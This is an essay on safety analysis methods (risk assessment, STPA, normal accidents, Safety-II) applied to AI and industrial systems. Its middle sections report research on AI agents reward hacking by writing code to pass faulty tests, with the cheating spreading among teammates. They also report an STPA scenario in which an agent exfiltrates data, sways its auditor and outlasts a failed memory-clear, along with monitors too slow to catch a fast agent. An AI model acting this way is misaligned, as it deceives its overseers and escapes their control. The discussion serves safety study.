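Hayes and Skogstad found that aircraft manufacturers and flight crews rely on certification and compliance with rules, while air traffic management depends more on assessing risks and on judgement under time pressure. One interviewee called air traffic management "barely controlled chaos". This difference matters for the boundary because an AI that suggests routes could affect both pilots and controllers. Certifying it as part of an aircraft would not show how controllers would respond when many aircraft asked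 for new routes at once. The interviews can suggest such problems, but they do not show how often they would occur.

### Good test scores and bad systems

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers repeatedly mistake a good component for a safe system. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model separates one class of cases from another. The paper accepts that such scores are necessary, but accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification.

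One of their examples is an American healthcare model that helped decide which patients should get extra care. It used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because less was spent on Black patients for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed this, since the mistake was in using costs to decide who needed care.

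A component can also behave differently when it operates alongside other components. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault, but some cheated by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated.

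Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file containing the code every teammate had submitted in the previous round, labeled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was empty, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated. Only the teams had received a sentence saying that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, and this turned out to be the cause. When single agents received the same sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

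Teammates had an even larger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to reduce cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The study covered 17 experiments, six models and about 20,000 agents.

Suppose a company tests one agent, finds a 7% cheating rate and deploys a team of 16. If the agents start out independent, there is a 69% chance that at least one of them cheats in the first round. If the others see that cheat accepted and 94% of them copy it, about 15 of the 16 end up cheating, compared with the one or so the company would expect from its test. Real work may offer fewer temptations than a deliberately faulty test, so these rates may not apply there. Still, the experiments show that the instructions and the shared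 file belong inside the boundary, because changing either one greatly changed what the same model did.

### Suppliers and shared models

A company that buys an AI may be unable to examine much of the system. Coldicutt's *An End-to-End View of AI Safety* summarises a review of more than 300 sources on AI in critical systems and on environmental and worker safety. The review found that buyers often lack the information they need to assess the risks, because suppliers do not disclose where their training data came from or how much hidden human labour a supposedly automated product involves. On the platform, the company may not know whether the supplier trained the AI on leaks in windy weather.

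Buyers may instead rely on a product's record elsewhere. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner by pointing to its successful use in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences, which Boeing did not tell pilots about, and fatal accidents followed. An AI model's good record in one product is evidence about the model in that product, with its particular users and data. The model may similarly fail in another product where the users and data are different.

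Reusing a model also means that one fault can affect every user at once. Suppose 100 platforms have an average of 0.2 leaks a year each, or 20 in total. In nine years out of ten, a platform's AI misses 1% of leaks. In the tenth, a faulty update makes it miss 41%, so the average is 5%. The chance that the AIs miss five or more leaks across the industry in one year is about 0.5% if every platform has a different supplier and the bad years are independent, but about 9% if all the platforms use the same model. Each platform's own risk is the same in both cases, so only someone who looks across platforms, such as a regulator, would find the difference.

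Coldicutt wants the boundary to include harm to workers who label data and to communities near mines and data centres. This widens the list of consequences rather than the list of causes. A company could reasonably leave these harms out of a study of gas fires, but it would still have to consider them when deciding whether to buy the AI. Keeping the two lists separate avoids a confusing argument about whether a data centre's water use is "part of" the platform.

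### The case against wide boundaries

A wide enough boundary can make an analysis impossible to finish. Ten parts have 45 possible pairwise interactions, and 100 parts have 4,950. In *On Components and Relations in Sociotechnical System*, Haavik argues that analysts should start from the relations in a particular system, because these shape what each component does. Haavik accepts that this takes more work than starting from standard components, but thinks the result is more precise. The extra work may be worthwhile for a new kind of platform but too much to repeat for every software update.

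Kroll and colleagues define an AI system so broadly that it includes cultural beliefs and "political-economic forces". This definition draws attention to how such forces affect safety, but it gives an analyst no obvious place to draw the boundary. Knowledge about the system also tends to become weaker as the boundary widens. For example, investigators could time the Uber software's decisions to a tenth of a second, but nobody could say how much a stricter Arizona law would have reduced the chance of the crash.

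A wide boundary can also blur responsibility. If the driver, the engineers, the managers, the state and the city all contributed, each can point to the others. Kroll and colleagues worry that a narrow focus, on the other hand, pushes responsibility onto front-line developers and users who cannot fix the wider problem. The NTSB dealt with both dangers by addressing each of its six recommendations to a particular body. For example, it asked Uber to finish building a safety management system and Arizona to review applications before allowing tests. An analyst can do the same by naming someone to deal with each important cause inside the boundary. Listing a cause that nobody can act on will not make anyone safer, although the cause may still matter.

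### Where to stop

Rasmussen recommends starting from a particular hazard and identifying the people whose decisions affect its control, an approach that Leveson's STAMP develops further. Starting from a hazard is more manageable than starting with the whole organisation. The analyst can then work outwards, asking whether a plausible change in each further factor would alter the decision. Factors that affect several barriers at once deserve special attention, because leaving them out makes the barriers look independent.

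*Safety management*, a paper that treats safety as a control problem, offers another test. It argues that successful control requires a model of the system, a way to observe its state, a way to influence it and a preference function that ranks possible outcomes. If a company can neither observe nor influence a factor, studying it in detail will probably achieve little, though the company may still need to protect itself against that factor. For example, Uber could not control where pedestrians crossed, but it could design its software to account for them.

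Applied to the risk of gas fires on the platform, these tests might give the following boundary.

| Factor | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' response to false alarms | Inside | It can push the platform over its fire limit, and the company can measure and improve it |
| Maintenance budget | Inside | A cut can disable both detector networks |
| Supplier's updates to the AI | Outside, as a written assumption | The company cannot inspect the model, but its contract can require notice of updates and time to retest |
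| National safety law | Outside, as a written assumption | The company must follow it and can review the analysis if it changes |
| Pay of the supplier's data labellers | Outside the fire analysis | It belongs in the decision to buy, unless there are signs that it affects the quality of the labels |

Each written assumption needs someone to monitor it and a specified change that would reopen the analysis. For the supplier's updates, the control-room manager could keep relying on the old fixed-threshold alarm until the new version has passed its tests. Changes inside the company should reopen the analysis too. An assessment of Uber's car with two people on board would no longer have applied once Uber removed one of them, even if the software had stayed the same.

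## Does system-theoretic hazard analysis replace risk assessment?

An event tree follows what happens when equipment breaks or people fail to act. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that methods such as this, which are based on chains of failures, are poorly suited to analysing software errors, complex human decisions and organisational problems.

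Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. In this model, an accident happens because nothing kept the system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not any part failed. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so the A320's software blocked them until it registered that the aircraft was on the ground. The signs of a landing were 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots. But the aircraft touched down on one side first and its wheels slid on the water. The reversers stayed off for nine seconds, and the aircraft ran off the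 runway, killing two people. John Thomas, Leveson's colleague at MIT, stresses in a set of slides (Thomas, 2018) that the software worked exactly as its designers intended. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives several more examples. In one, the legs of the Mars Polar Lander produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers could have expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

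A fault tree could have included either problem, since an analyst can add "wheels slide on a wet runway" as a cause. The hard part is thinking of it. An analyst who goes through a list of parts asking how each could fail has no particular reason to ask how an accident could happen when they all work.

STAMP's central claim, that accidents result from inadequate control, is harder to test than these examples suggest. Leveson and Thomas say that the model omits no causes, and it counts component failures as inadequate control too. If a valve wears out, someone failed to control the wear. Almost any accident can be described this way afterwards, so the description is little evidence for the model. A better test is whether STPA helps analysts find problems before an accident.

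### Four steps on the gas-warning AI

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first asks stakeholders which losses they want to prevent. On the gas platform these might be death or injury (L-1) and lost production (L-2). The analyst then lists the hazards. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard more narrowly than most engineers do, as a state that the system should never be in and that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Pressurised gas in a pipe is not a hazard in STPA, because the platform cannot work without it. The platform's hazards include "escaping gas keeps flowing" (H-1, which can lead to both losses) and "production stops when nothing is leaking" (H-2, which leads to L-2). The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the platform must stop escaping gas".

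Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The platform manager sets the AI's sensitivity and the shift pattern, and the operators close and reopen the valves. Commands go down the diagram and feedback goes up. The AI's warning counts as feedback because the AI has no authority over the operators. Drawing the diagram can already expose a gap. For example, if the supplier updates the AI but never learns which warnings the operators ignored, it lacks the feedback it needs to control the AI well.

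The analyst then identifies unsafe control actions by checking each command for four ways it could be unsafe. Each entry must state the situation that makes the action unsafe.

| Type | Operators close the valves | Manager raises the AI's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Operators leave the valves open while gas is leaking | Manager leaves the setting alone although the AI is missing small leaks |
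| Provided | Operators close the valves when nothing is leaking | Manager raises it when operators already get many false alarms |
| Wrong time or order | Operators close the valves after gas has built up | Manager raises it before testing how operators will respond |
| Wrong duration | Operators reopen the valves before anyone has sealed the leak | Does not apply to a single change of setting |

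Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. Operators might leave the valves open during a leak because they are following a procedure that requires a second alarm, or because a manager has told them to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. Their picture of the situation, which STPA calls a process model, may also be wrong. Perhaps the AI gave no warning because a technician miscalibrated the detectors, or it gave a correct warning that the operators took for another false alarm. The analyst also considers safe commands that have no effect, as when an operator presses the button and a valve sticks.

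The analysis now includes the false-alarm problem, which the platform's event tree left out. The manager's decision to raise the sensitivity appears in the table, and the operators' disbelief of the alarms appears in the last step. A good analyst might have found the problem anyway, but this method prompts analysts to look for it.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe action are provably complete, but the analysis can still be incomplete because someone has to think of the situations in which an action would be unsafe and the reasons it might happen. In later slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal structure for the last step, partly because new practitioners get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

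STPA also does not let an analyst exclude an unsafe action from the analysis because a safeguard exists, since in the worst case the safeguard may fail too. Hydrogen fuelling of ships, discussed earlier, shows why this rule is useful. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, describe an AI that forecasts how a leak will spread and a separate emergency shutdown that contains no AI. They argue that this independence keeps faults in the AI's supporting components from compromising safety.

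However, the two systems take the same input data, so a sensor that reads too low could both make the forecast reassuring and delay the shutdown. An analyst who noted only that the shutdown is independent of the AI could miss that both depend on the same sensors.

### The case against likelihood

STPA is designed not to produce probabilities. Leveson (2019), in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, calls the likelihood of an accident "impossible to predict with any accuracy". The article is mainly about the risk matrix, a grid that rates each event by severity and likelihood, but most of its objections apply more widely.

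Past failure rates describe past systems, and companies usually build a new system because the old one no longer suits them. Even an unchanged design faces new conditions when people start using it differently. Software does not wear out, and a second copy of a flawed program offers no protection because it has the same flaws. Most software accidents, as with the Mars lander, come from flawed requirements, which careful programming does not correct. People also judge likelihood poorly, and may dismiss an event as improbable only because they cannot easily imagine how it would happen.

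The handbook gives an example of a badly wrong estimate. A manufacturer calculated that cells in its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would take more than 11 years to fly that long, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

Leveson and Thomas also raise a more basic objection that probabilities require events to vary randomly, and neither software nor people satisfy that assumption. This is the weakest part of the case. A software flaw may be constant, but the conditions that trigger it vary. The A320's software would have delayed the reversers on every landing like the one in Warsaw, and how often such landings occur depends on the weather. The gas-warning AI is also software, and one supplier's version missed 50 of 1,000 real leaks, which is a usable frequency. Aven's probabilities are degrees of belief,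 so they don't require a random process.

Some of the other objections, such as Leveson's complaints that analysts rate failures one at a time and assume that crews will respond correctly, apply only to poor risk assessments. Fault trees combine failures through AND gates, and human reliability analysis accounts for the chance that crews respond incorrectly.

The objection about missing causes is much stronger. A degree of belief that a program has no dangerous gap in its requirements may rest on almost no evidence, and a low risk estimate can hide that. Aven and Leveson both see this problem with reporting a number alone, but Aven would add a grade for strength of knowledge, while Leveson would rather leave the number out.

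### Ranking without likelihood

Risk scientists reply that a company cannot fix everything at once. Aven and Thekdi made this point about resilience, and it applies even more to STPA, which produces long lists. With only 25 commands and four types of unsafe action, an analyst has 100 combinations to consider. If half of these yield one unsafe action each, and each unsafe action has three scenarios, the company has 150 scenarios. STPA links each scenario to the losses it could cause, so the company can begin with those that could kill someone, but on a gas platform that might still be most of them.

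Leveson accepts that engineers need priorities and suggests replacing likelihood with the strength of the available controls. Causes that engineers can eliminate by design get the best rating, followed by causes they can make rarer by design, causes they can detect and mitigate, and finally causes they can control only through training and procedures. Leveson's group used a more elaborate version for NASA to compare hundreds of possible designs for crewed space missions, none of which had a useful accident record.

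Engineers can check this scale against the design, but it can give the same rating to two problems that differ greatly in frequency. Suppose operators on the platform dismiss 20% of real warnings after months of false alarms, and close the valves on the wrong pipe in one leak out of 1,000. If training is the only control for both problems, both get the worst rating. With 0.2 leaks a year, of which the AI detects 95%, operators would dismiss a real warning about 0.038 times a year and close the wrong valves 0.0002 times, so the first problem is 190 times as frequent. Leveson acknowledges that the scale assumes stronger controls make an accident less likely, so it still contains a judgement of likelihood.

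The opposite mistake is to rank scenarios by unsupported numbers. A company can measure the 20% in a simulator, but the one in 1,000 may be a guess by someone who has never seen it happen. If both figures were guesses, the factor of 190 would be meaningless, and Leveson's scale would be the better guide. The company can use different kinds of ranking for different scenarios, depending on what it knows about each.

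### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas report that many evaluations have compared STPA with fault trees, event trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each component can fail and what would follow. They write that in every evaluation STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. This claim would carry more weight from a neutral source, since Leveson and Thomas developed and teach the method, and for details they refer readers to presentations at MIT's STPA workshops.

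Japan's space agency tried STPA experimentally on an unmanned spacecraft, according to slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. With it, the agency found everything in its fault tree analysis, plus further scenarios involving design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions. This is partly because an analyst who draws a fault tree of component failures is not looking for design flaws. The slides say only that STPA can "(theoretically)" cover more than other methods.

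Leveson's own group compared STPA with the official risk assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter. The official assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, on the grounds that the hardware had backups and the developers had worked rigorously. STPA identified realistic scenarios in which this loss could happen. It also covered the loss of communication that contributed to a 1994 accident, in which American fighters shot down friendly helicopters, while the official risk matrix omitted that combination of conditions. The omission counts against the official assessment, but Leveson's group published its analysis more than 20 years after the accident, so the result does not show that STPA can predict accidents.

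In another case, a navy relied on the official assessment of a vessel and ignored the STPA results, and within two months the ship collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson writes that the cause "sounds like" a scenario STPA had identified, and calls this evidence anecdotal. The resemblance is suggestive, but a list of 150 scenarios is more likely than a list of 20 to include one that resembles the next accident.

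The effort STPA requires is also uncertain. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This shows that a small STPA can be worthwhile, but no second team tried another method for comparison, and Thomas co-wrote the report on the pilot. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of how governments oversee algorithms, asked participants only to help map the control structure because STPA as a whole is so complex.

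A fair comparison of STPA with failure-based methods would give separate teams the same system and the same number of hours, and would hide any past accidents from them. It would also have to count scenarios that turned out to be trivial or impossible, since a longer list is not necessarily better. Current evidence makes it plausible that STPA finds design flaws and bad interactions that failure-based methods miss. It does not establish how many of these matter, or whether STPA misses anything the other methods find.

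### STPA on AI

The method seems well suited to AI because an AI can do exactly what its training led it to do and still contribute to an accident, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied it to AI in *From Silos to Systems: Process-Oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems* (2024). According to Mylius's summary, they used case studies of narrow AI systems to show how unsafe control actions can lead to losses.

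Mylius applied STPA to a scenario at a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable models. Staff use an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness for research on the company's confidential code. Other models and a human auditor check the agent's work, and a safety team can shut it down. Mylius listed 18 hazards and followed one of them, the agent sending confidential data outside the company, through all four steps of STPA.

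Several of the resulting scenarios have little to do with the model's abilities. The safety team might detect a problem but delay the shutdown, because the research is urgent and security staff lack the authority to insist. The agent might persuade the auditor to approve suspicious work, because the two can communicate. A command to clear the agent's memory might fail without anyone noticing, because nothing checks that it worked. Testing the agent alone would be unlikely to reveal the delayed shutdown or the failed command.

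Mylius compared the results with an existing outline of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The outline did not aim to be exhaustive, so it was easy to improve on. Mylius also acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same problems. The study therefore supports using a systematic method more than it supports STPA in particular. Mylius recommends that a company have one or two people try STPA, record the cost, and compare the results with the risks it has already identified. That would be a better test than another demonstration on a hypothetical company.

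Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, propose combining STPA with two related methods. They studied a generic AI developer whose coding agents can change the developer's own software, and reconstructed its safeguards from public documents. One of the related methods, STECA, checks whether a plan names a controller and a source of feedback for each task. The documents described monitoring and access controls in some detail, but did not identify who assesses catastrophic risks or who can pause a deployment. They named someone with authority to expand a deployment, but no one with authority to cut it back. Carlucci and colleagues note that such people may exist inside the companies.

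System-theoretic hazard analysis also examines whether safeguards act fast enough. If monitoring takes 30 minutes to flag a problem and an agent makes one change every ten seconds, the agent can make 180 changes before anyone knows, even though the monitor is working as intended.

Carlucci and colleagues decided against estimating probabilities because there is no agreed way to divide a loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how models are inclined to behave are still immature. But their own method has a weakness that Aven's critics would recognise, since they expect different analysts working from the same documents to produce different control structures and hazards. The method makes these judgements visible, which helps reviewers challenge them, but this is also the main defence of subjective probabilities.

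The last step of STPA is also harder to apply to a trained model. In that step the analyst asks whether the controller's decision rule is flawed, and a neural network has no written rules to read, unlike an operator who follows written procedures. *RL-STPA* (2026) proposes reinterpreting the STPA steps for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error how to control something. On the gas platform, the analyst might have to test the controller in the situations that STPA has identified, such as small leaks on windy days, instead of reading its rule.

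Analysts can reject fault trees for AI and still estimate likelihood. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, agrees with Leveson that methods for random hardware failures do not suit software or AI, but recommends building on an American military standard whose risk matrix Leveson uses as the example of a flawed one. In one illustration, Khlaaf rates biased output from a language model as "occasional", meaning a probability between 0.001 and 0.1. The range spans a factor of 100, and its meaning depends on what counts as one occasion. If each response counts as one occasion and the model gives a million responses a day, the range runs from 1,000 to 100,000 biased responses a day. Khlaaf's main proposal, that developers specify the conditions in which a system is meant to operate before anyone assesses its risks, would help here.

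### Is AI safety stuck in technical terms?

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws a broader conclusion from Leveson's work. The paper responds to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts wrote for governments. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who also co-wrote *From Silos to Systems*, objects that the report concentrates on technical ways to reduce risk, although it acknowledges that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. The report also recommends system safety approaches, but not in its executive summary.

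Dobbe argues that AI researchers confuse safety with the reliability of a model. Leveson's *Safety-III* illustrates the difference with a gun that always fires, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping centre but safe only in the desert. Dobbe concludes that engineers can design safety into a whole system but never solely into a model, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

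Dobbe is right about reliability, as the platform's false alarms show, but the claim about design needs qualifying. Although a safe model cannot guarantee a safe system, a flaw in a model can endanger every system that uses it. If the supplier retrains the AI on leaks in windy weather, all 100 platforms that use it may become safer at once, and no single platform could have made that change. Technical work on models is therefore part of system safety, and Dobbe's criticism applies to research that is limited to such work.

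Calling a safe general-purpose model an oxymoron is also too strong, because a developer can analyse particular uses, as Mylius did, and restrict or monitor the rest. Nobody can list a model's hazards without knowing how people will use it, so calling it "safe" without qualification may not be meaningful. But a developer can meaningfully claim that it is safe for the analysed uses with those safeguards in place.

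### Using both methods

Leveson writes in *Safety-III* that systems theory is meant to augment the older decompositional and statistical approaches, not replace them. Other researchers have already combined the methods. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, cites work that pairs STPA with FMEA for road vehicles and with fault trees for mobile robots.

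Starting with STPA makes sense because it needs only a concept of the system, whereas a fault tree needs a fairly detailed design. STPA's scenarios can then show which branches are missing from an event tree. The platform's event tree assumed that gas never ignites once the valves are shut, but the table of unsafe actions includes operators reopening them before anyone has sealed the leak. They might do this because the AI's warning has stopped, or because the previous shift did not mention the repair.

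Nobody knows how often operators would reopen the valves too early, but the analyst can calculate what rate would bring the platform to its hypothetical limit of one fire in 300 years. Operators successfully close the valves 0.171 times a year. If they reopen them too early after 1% of closures, and the gas ignites in 10% of those cases, as before, fires rise from 0.0029 to 0.0031 a year. At 5%, they rise to 0.0038. The platform reaches the limit at about 2.5%, or one closure in 40. The company has no records or simulator tests, so it has little reason to be confident that the true figure is lower.

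Event trees have no loops, so scenarios with feedback are harder to fit into them. For example, false alarms make operators slower to respond, which may lead the manager to change the AI's sensitivity, which changes the number of false alarms. The analyst would have to calculate the tree several times, for instance with the operators' failure rate in the first month and again after six months. STPA describes the loop but does not estimate how far the failure rate will rise, so the manager needs measurements from the control room for that.

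A company also does not need to estimate a probability when the remedy is cheap. It could fit a lock that keeps the valves shut until the detectors read no gas, without estimating whether operators would reopen them too early in 1% or 5% of cases. It should then repeat the STPA with the lock included, because a miscalibrated detector could unlock the valves while gas is still escaping.

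## Do theories of accidents, reliability and resilience go beyond risk?

STPA, like a fault tree, is a method for examining a particular system. Three other schools of thought make general claims about why complex systems fail or succeed. Normal accident theory holds that some systems will eventually have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Other researchers study high-reliability organisations, which run such systems but rarely have accidents. Safety-II, proposed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, is about how everyday work usually succeeds. All three offer advice that a company can follow without calculating a probability, but Aven thinks they still need the concept of risk.

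### Accidents despite everyone's efforts

The American sociologist Charles Perrow began developing normal accident theory in 1979, in a position paper on the Three Mile Island accident. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) sorts systems along two dimensions. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot understand in time. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next, so there is little slack to stop a failure from spreading. Small failures are inevitable, and a system with both features will occasionally turn them into a disaster.

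*Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) explains why Perrow thought better management could not solve this problem. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because there is no time to improvise. If the system is also complex, it needs decentralised control too, because only people close to the trouble can work out what is happening. On the gas platform, a fast leak needs a fixed response from the control room, while a puzzling set of readings needs someone near the pipe who can use their own judgement. Perrow thought that no organisation could do both in the long run.

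Adding safeguards may not help either, because they make the system more complex. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, recommends dividing systems into modules, so that a failure in one does not spread and engineers can test each separately. The platform could have separate sections of pipe, each with its own detectors and valves. A single AI that interpreted the data from every section would partly undo that separation. Perrow concluded that society should abandon potentially catastrophic systems that cannot be divided into modules, including existing nuclear plants.

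The theory is hard to test because Perrow counts an accident as normal only when everyone tries hard to be safe and failures still combine in an unexpected way. Perrow predicted a major nuclear disaster within a decade of 1984, and Chernobyl followed in 1986. But Perrow does not count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents, because managers at both had failed to take safety seriously enough. The two disasters therefore support Perrow's warning about nuclear power more than the theory behind it. Investigators can also nearly always find a management failure after an accident. Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, admits that "almost anything can be declared the cause of an accident". If so, few accidents will qualify as normal, and the theory is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting disasters.

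### Organisations that rarely fail

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) drew on fieldwork in American air traffic control, on the navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and at a California electricity company that ran a nuclear plant. All three used hazardous, complex and tightly coupled technology, yet were far more reliable than organisation theory predicted.

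Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*) had expected aircraft carriers to run on a strict hierarchy with a constant series of formal orders. They were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked from day to day. Flight operations were so complicated that nobody on or off the ship could know every task they required. High-reliability researchers concluded that an organisation can escape Perrow's dilemma if its leaders set the basis for decisions centrally and let people on the spot make them. Such organisations also rely on redundancy, so that a second person or component can take over if the first fails.

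Perrow's side is more doubtful about redundancy, because a backup may depend on the same conditions as the thing it backs up. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber O-rings sealing a joint in its booster rocket, but both were sensitive to the weather and both failed during the launch.

The organisations' good records are weaker evidence against Perrow's theory than they seem. If the theory implied one catastrophe per organisation every 100 years, three organisations would still have a 55% chance of going 20 years without one. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the researchers studied parts of larger organisations, which did not necessarily represent the whole. It also describes an army gun drill that still included a soldier whose original job had been to hold the horses. Reliable organisations probably have outdated practices too, so not everything they do can be assumed to make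 them reliable. To find out which practices matter, researchers would need to compare reliable organisations with similar ones that had accidents.

Leveson objects that this research confuses reliability with safety, a confusion that Dobbe also criticises in AI research. A hospital can follow a procedure perfectly for years and then harm patients with it during a pandemic, because the procedure suited only normal conditions.

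### Learning from what goes right

Hollnagel was one of the founders of resilience engineering, which studies how organisations keep working through disturbances. Safety-II grew out of this field and defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions. Hollnagel contrasts it with "Safety-I", in which safety means that as few things as possible go wrong. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020), a critique of Safety-II, groups it with two similar movements, "Safety Differently" and "Human and Organizational Performance".

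Hollnagel argues that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments. For example, an operator on the gas platform who receives a warning might phone a colleague near the pipe before closing the valves. The call usually avoids an unnecessary shutdown, but during a fast leak it could use up the time needed to prevent a fire. An investigator who studied only the fire might judge the call an error and ban such calls, without learning why operators make them or how often they help.

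Successes are also much more common than failures, so they offer more to study. The platform's AI gives about 0.19 warnings of real leaks a year, and operators fail to act on 10% of them. A company that learned only from those failures would wait about 53 years for one. If the AI also gave 40 false alarms a year, the company could watch how operators handled them, and might notice within months that operators were taking longer to respond.

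This is a good argument for studying ordinary work, but it is less convincing as a definition of safety. Counting the things that go right would make an operator who ignored every warning on the platform look nearly perfect. Of every 40.19 warnings, 40 are false, so this operator would make the right decision 99.5% of the time.

Hollnagel could reply that ignoring warnings is not success under varying conditions, because it fails as soon as there is a leak. But this reply defines success as avoiding a bad outcome. Haavik reports the same objection from other critics, who say that Safety-II turns back into Safety-I once someone specifies what counts as success.

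### Does anyone practise Safety-I?

In 2020, Leveson published a long attack on Safety-II, arguing that Hollnagel's Safety-I is a straw man. Hollnagel describes Safety-I as reactive and says it treats people mainly as a hazard and variations in their work as harmful. In 40 years of safety engineering, Leveson had not come across any industry that worked this way. Engineers talk about "unknown unknowns", so they do not believe they can foresee everything. They often keep people in a system because people can deal with problems that the machines cannot. Leveson also accuses Hollnagel of citing almost no engineering literature and of mixing up workplace safety with the safety of products and systems, which are very different fields.

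In a later paper on healthcare, Leveson points out that hospitals do not wait for a crisis before introducing infection control or protective equipment. She also objects that Hollnagel's phrase "goes right" is too vague. Hollnagel writes that making things go right matters, or ought to matter, more than preventing them from going wrong. If going right means that a chemical plant meets its daily quota, and going wrong means that it releases toxic chemicals, this claim is absurd. If going right means having no accident, the two aims are the same, so neither can matter more than the other.

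Leveson is persuasive about the definition and about prevention, but the straw-man charge is only partly fair. Leveson's healthcare paper reprints Hollnagel's table comparing Safety-I with Safety-II and adds a column for standard safety engineering. According to that column, engineers explain hazards by linear chains of failure events and investigate accidents to find the root cause. This is close to Hollnagel's account of Safety-I, in which failures and malfunctions cause accidents, and it is the view Leveson developed STAMP to replace. Hollnagel and Leveson therefore share one of their main complaints about older methods.

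They also disagree less about what to do than their language suggests, and much of their practical dispute is about how to divide a limited budget. Leveson notes with some frustration that Hollnagel criticises current practices for 200 pages and then recommends keeping them alongside Safety-II. She accepts that a few parts of Safety-II might be useful, but fears that it will take money and attention away from more successful methods.

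Leveson's strongest point is that people who have gone a long time without an accident often believe that the risk has fallen, when only their perception of it has changed. They may then take less care, which increases the risk. Studying normal work on the platform could reveal such carelessness, but only if the observers knew which shortcuts would be dangerous during a leak.

### Resilience as risk management

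*A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* (Aven, 2022) finds that the literature on these approaches has paid limited attention to risk. It argues that the concepts and methods of risk analysis could help people understand the approaches, decide which is suitable and apply them.

In the 2025 University of Stavanger podcast, Aven sees some value in studying what goes right but agrees with Leveson. Aven argues that a definition of safety must refer to undesired outcomes, their severity, and uncertainty. The operator who ignores every warning shows why all three matter. Explaining what is wrong with this operator's 99.5% record requires referring to fires, and counting a missed leak as worse than a needless shutdown requires considering severity. Uncertainty matters because the platform has a 68% chance of going two years without a real warning, so two apparently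 successful years might reveal nothing about how operators respond to real warnings.

Aven argues that improving resilience is a way of managing risk, so some researchers' statements that resilience needs more attention than risk, or goes beyond it, "have no meaning". Aven concedes that traditional frameworks do not necessarily cover resilience, and that ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, does not address it. The claim is therefore about what risk management should include, and a resilience researcher could reasonably say that something was missing at a company that followed the standard.

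Aven also returns to the argument, made with Thekdi, that a company with limited resources must assess risk to decide where to improve its resilience. He adds that crude judgements of likelihood and evidence can guide this choice.

### Preparing without a list of scenarios

Resilience researchers can reply that the most useful preparations don't depend on any list of scenarios. An experienced crew and slack in the schedule can help in an emergency that nobody predicted, and Aven accepts that redundancy can too.

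The Challenger O-rings show the limit of this reply. Engineers can add a second seal without asking what might go wrong, but to tell whether it will work when the first fails, they need to ask what could disable both. At Fukushima, the emergency generators were reportedly in a basement that could flood, so the tsunami that made them necessary could also knock them out. A company can prepare without a complete list of scenarios, but it still needs to look for causes that could make a system and its backup fail together.

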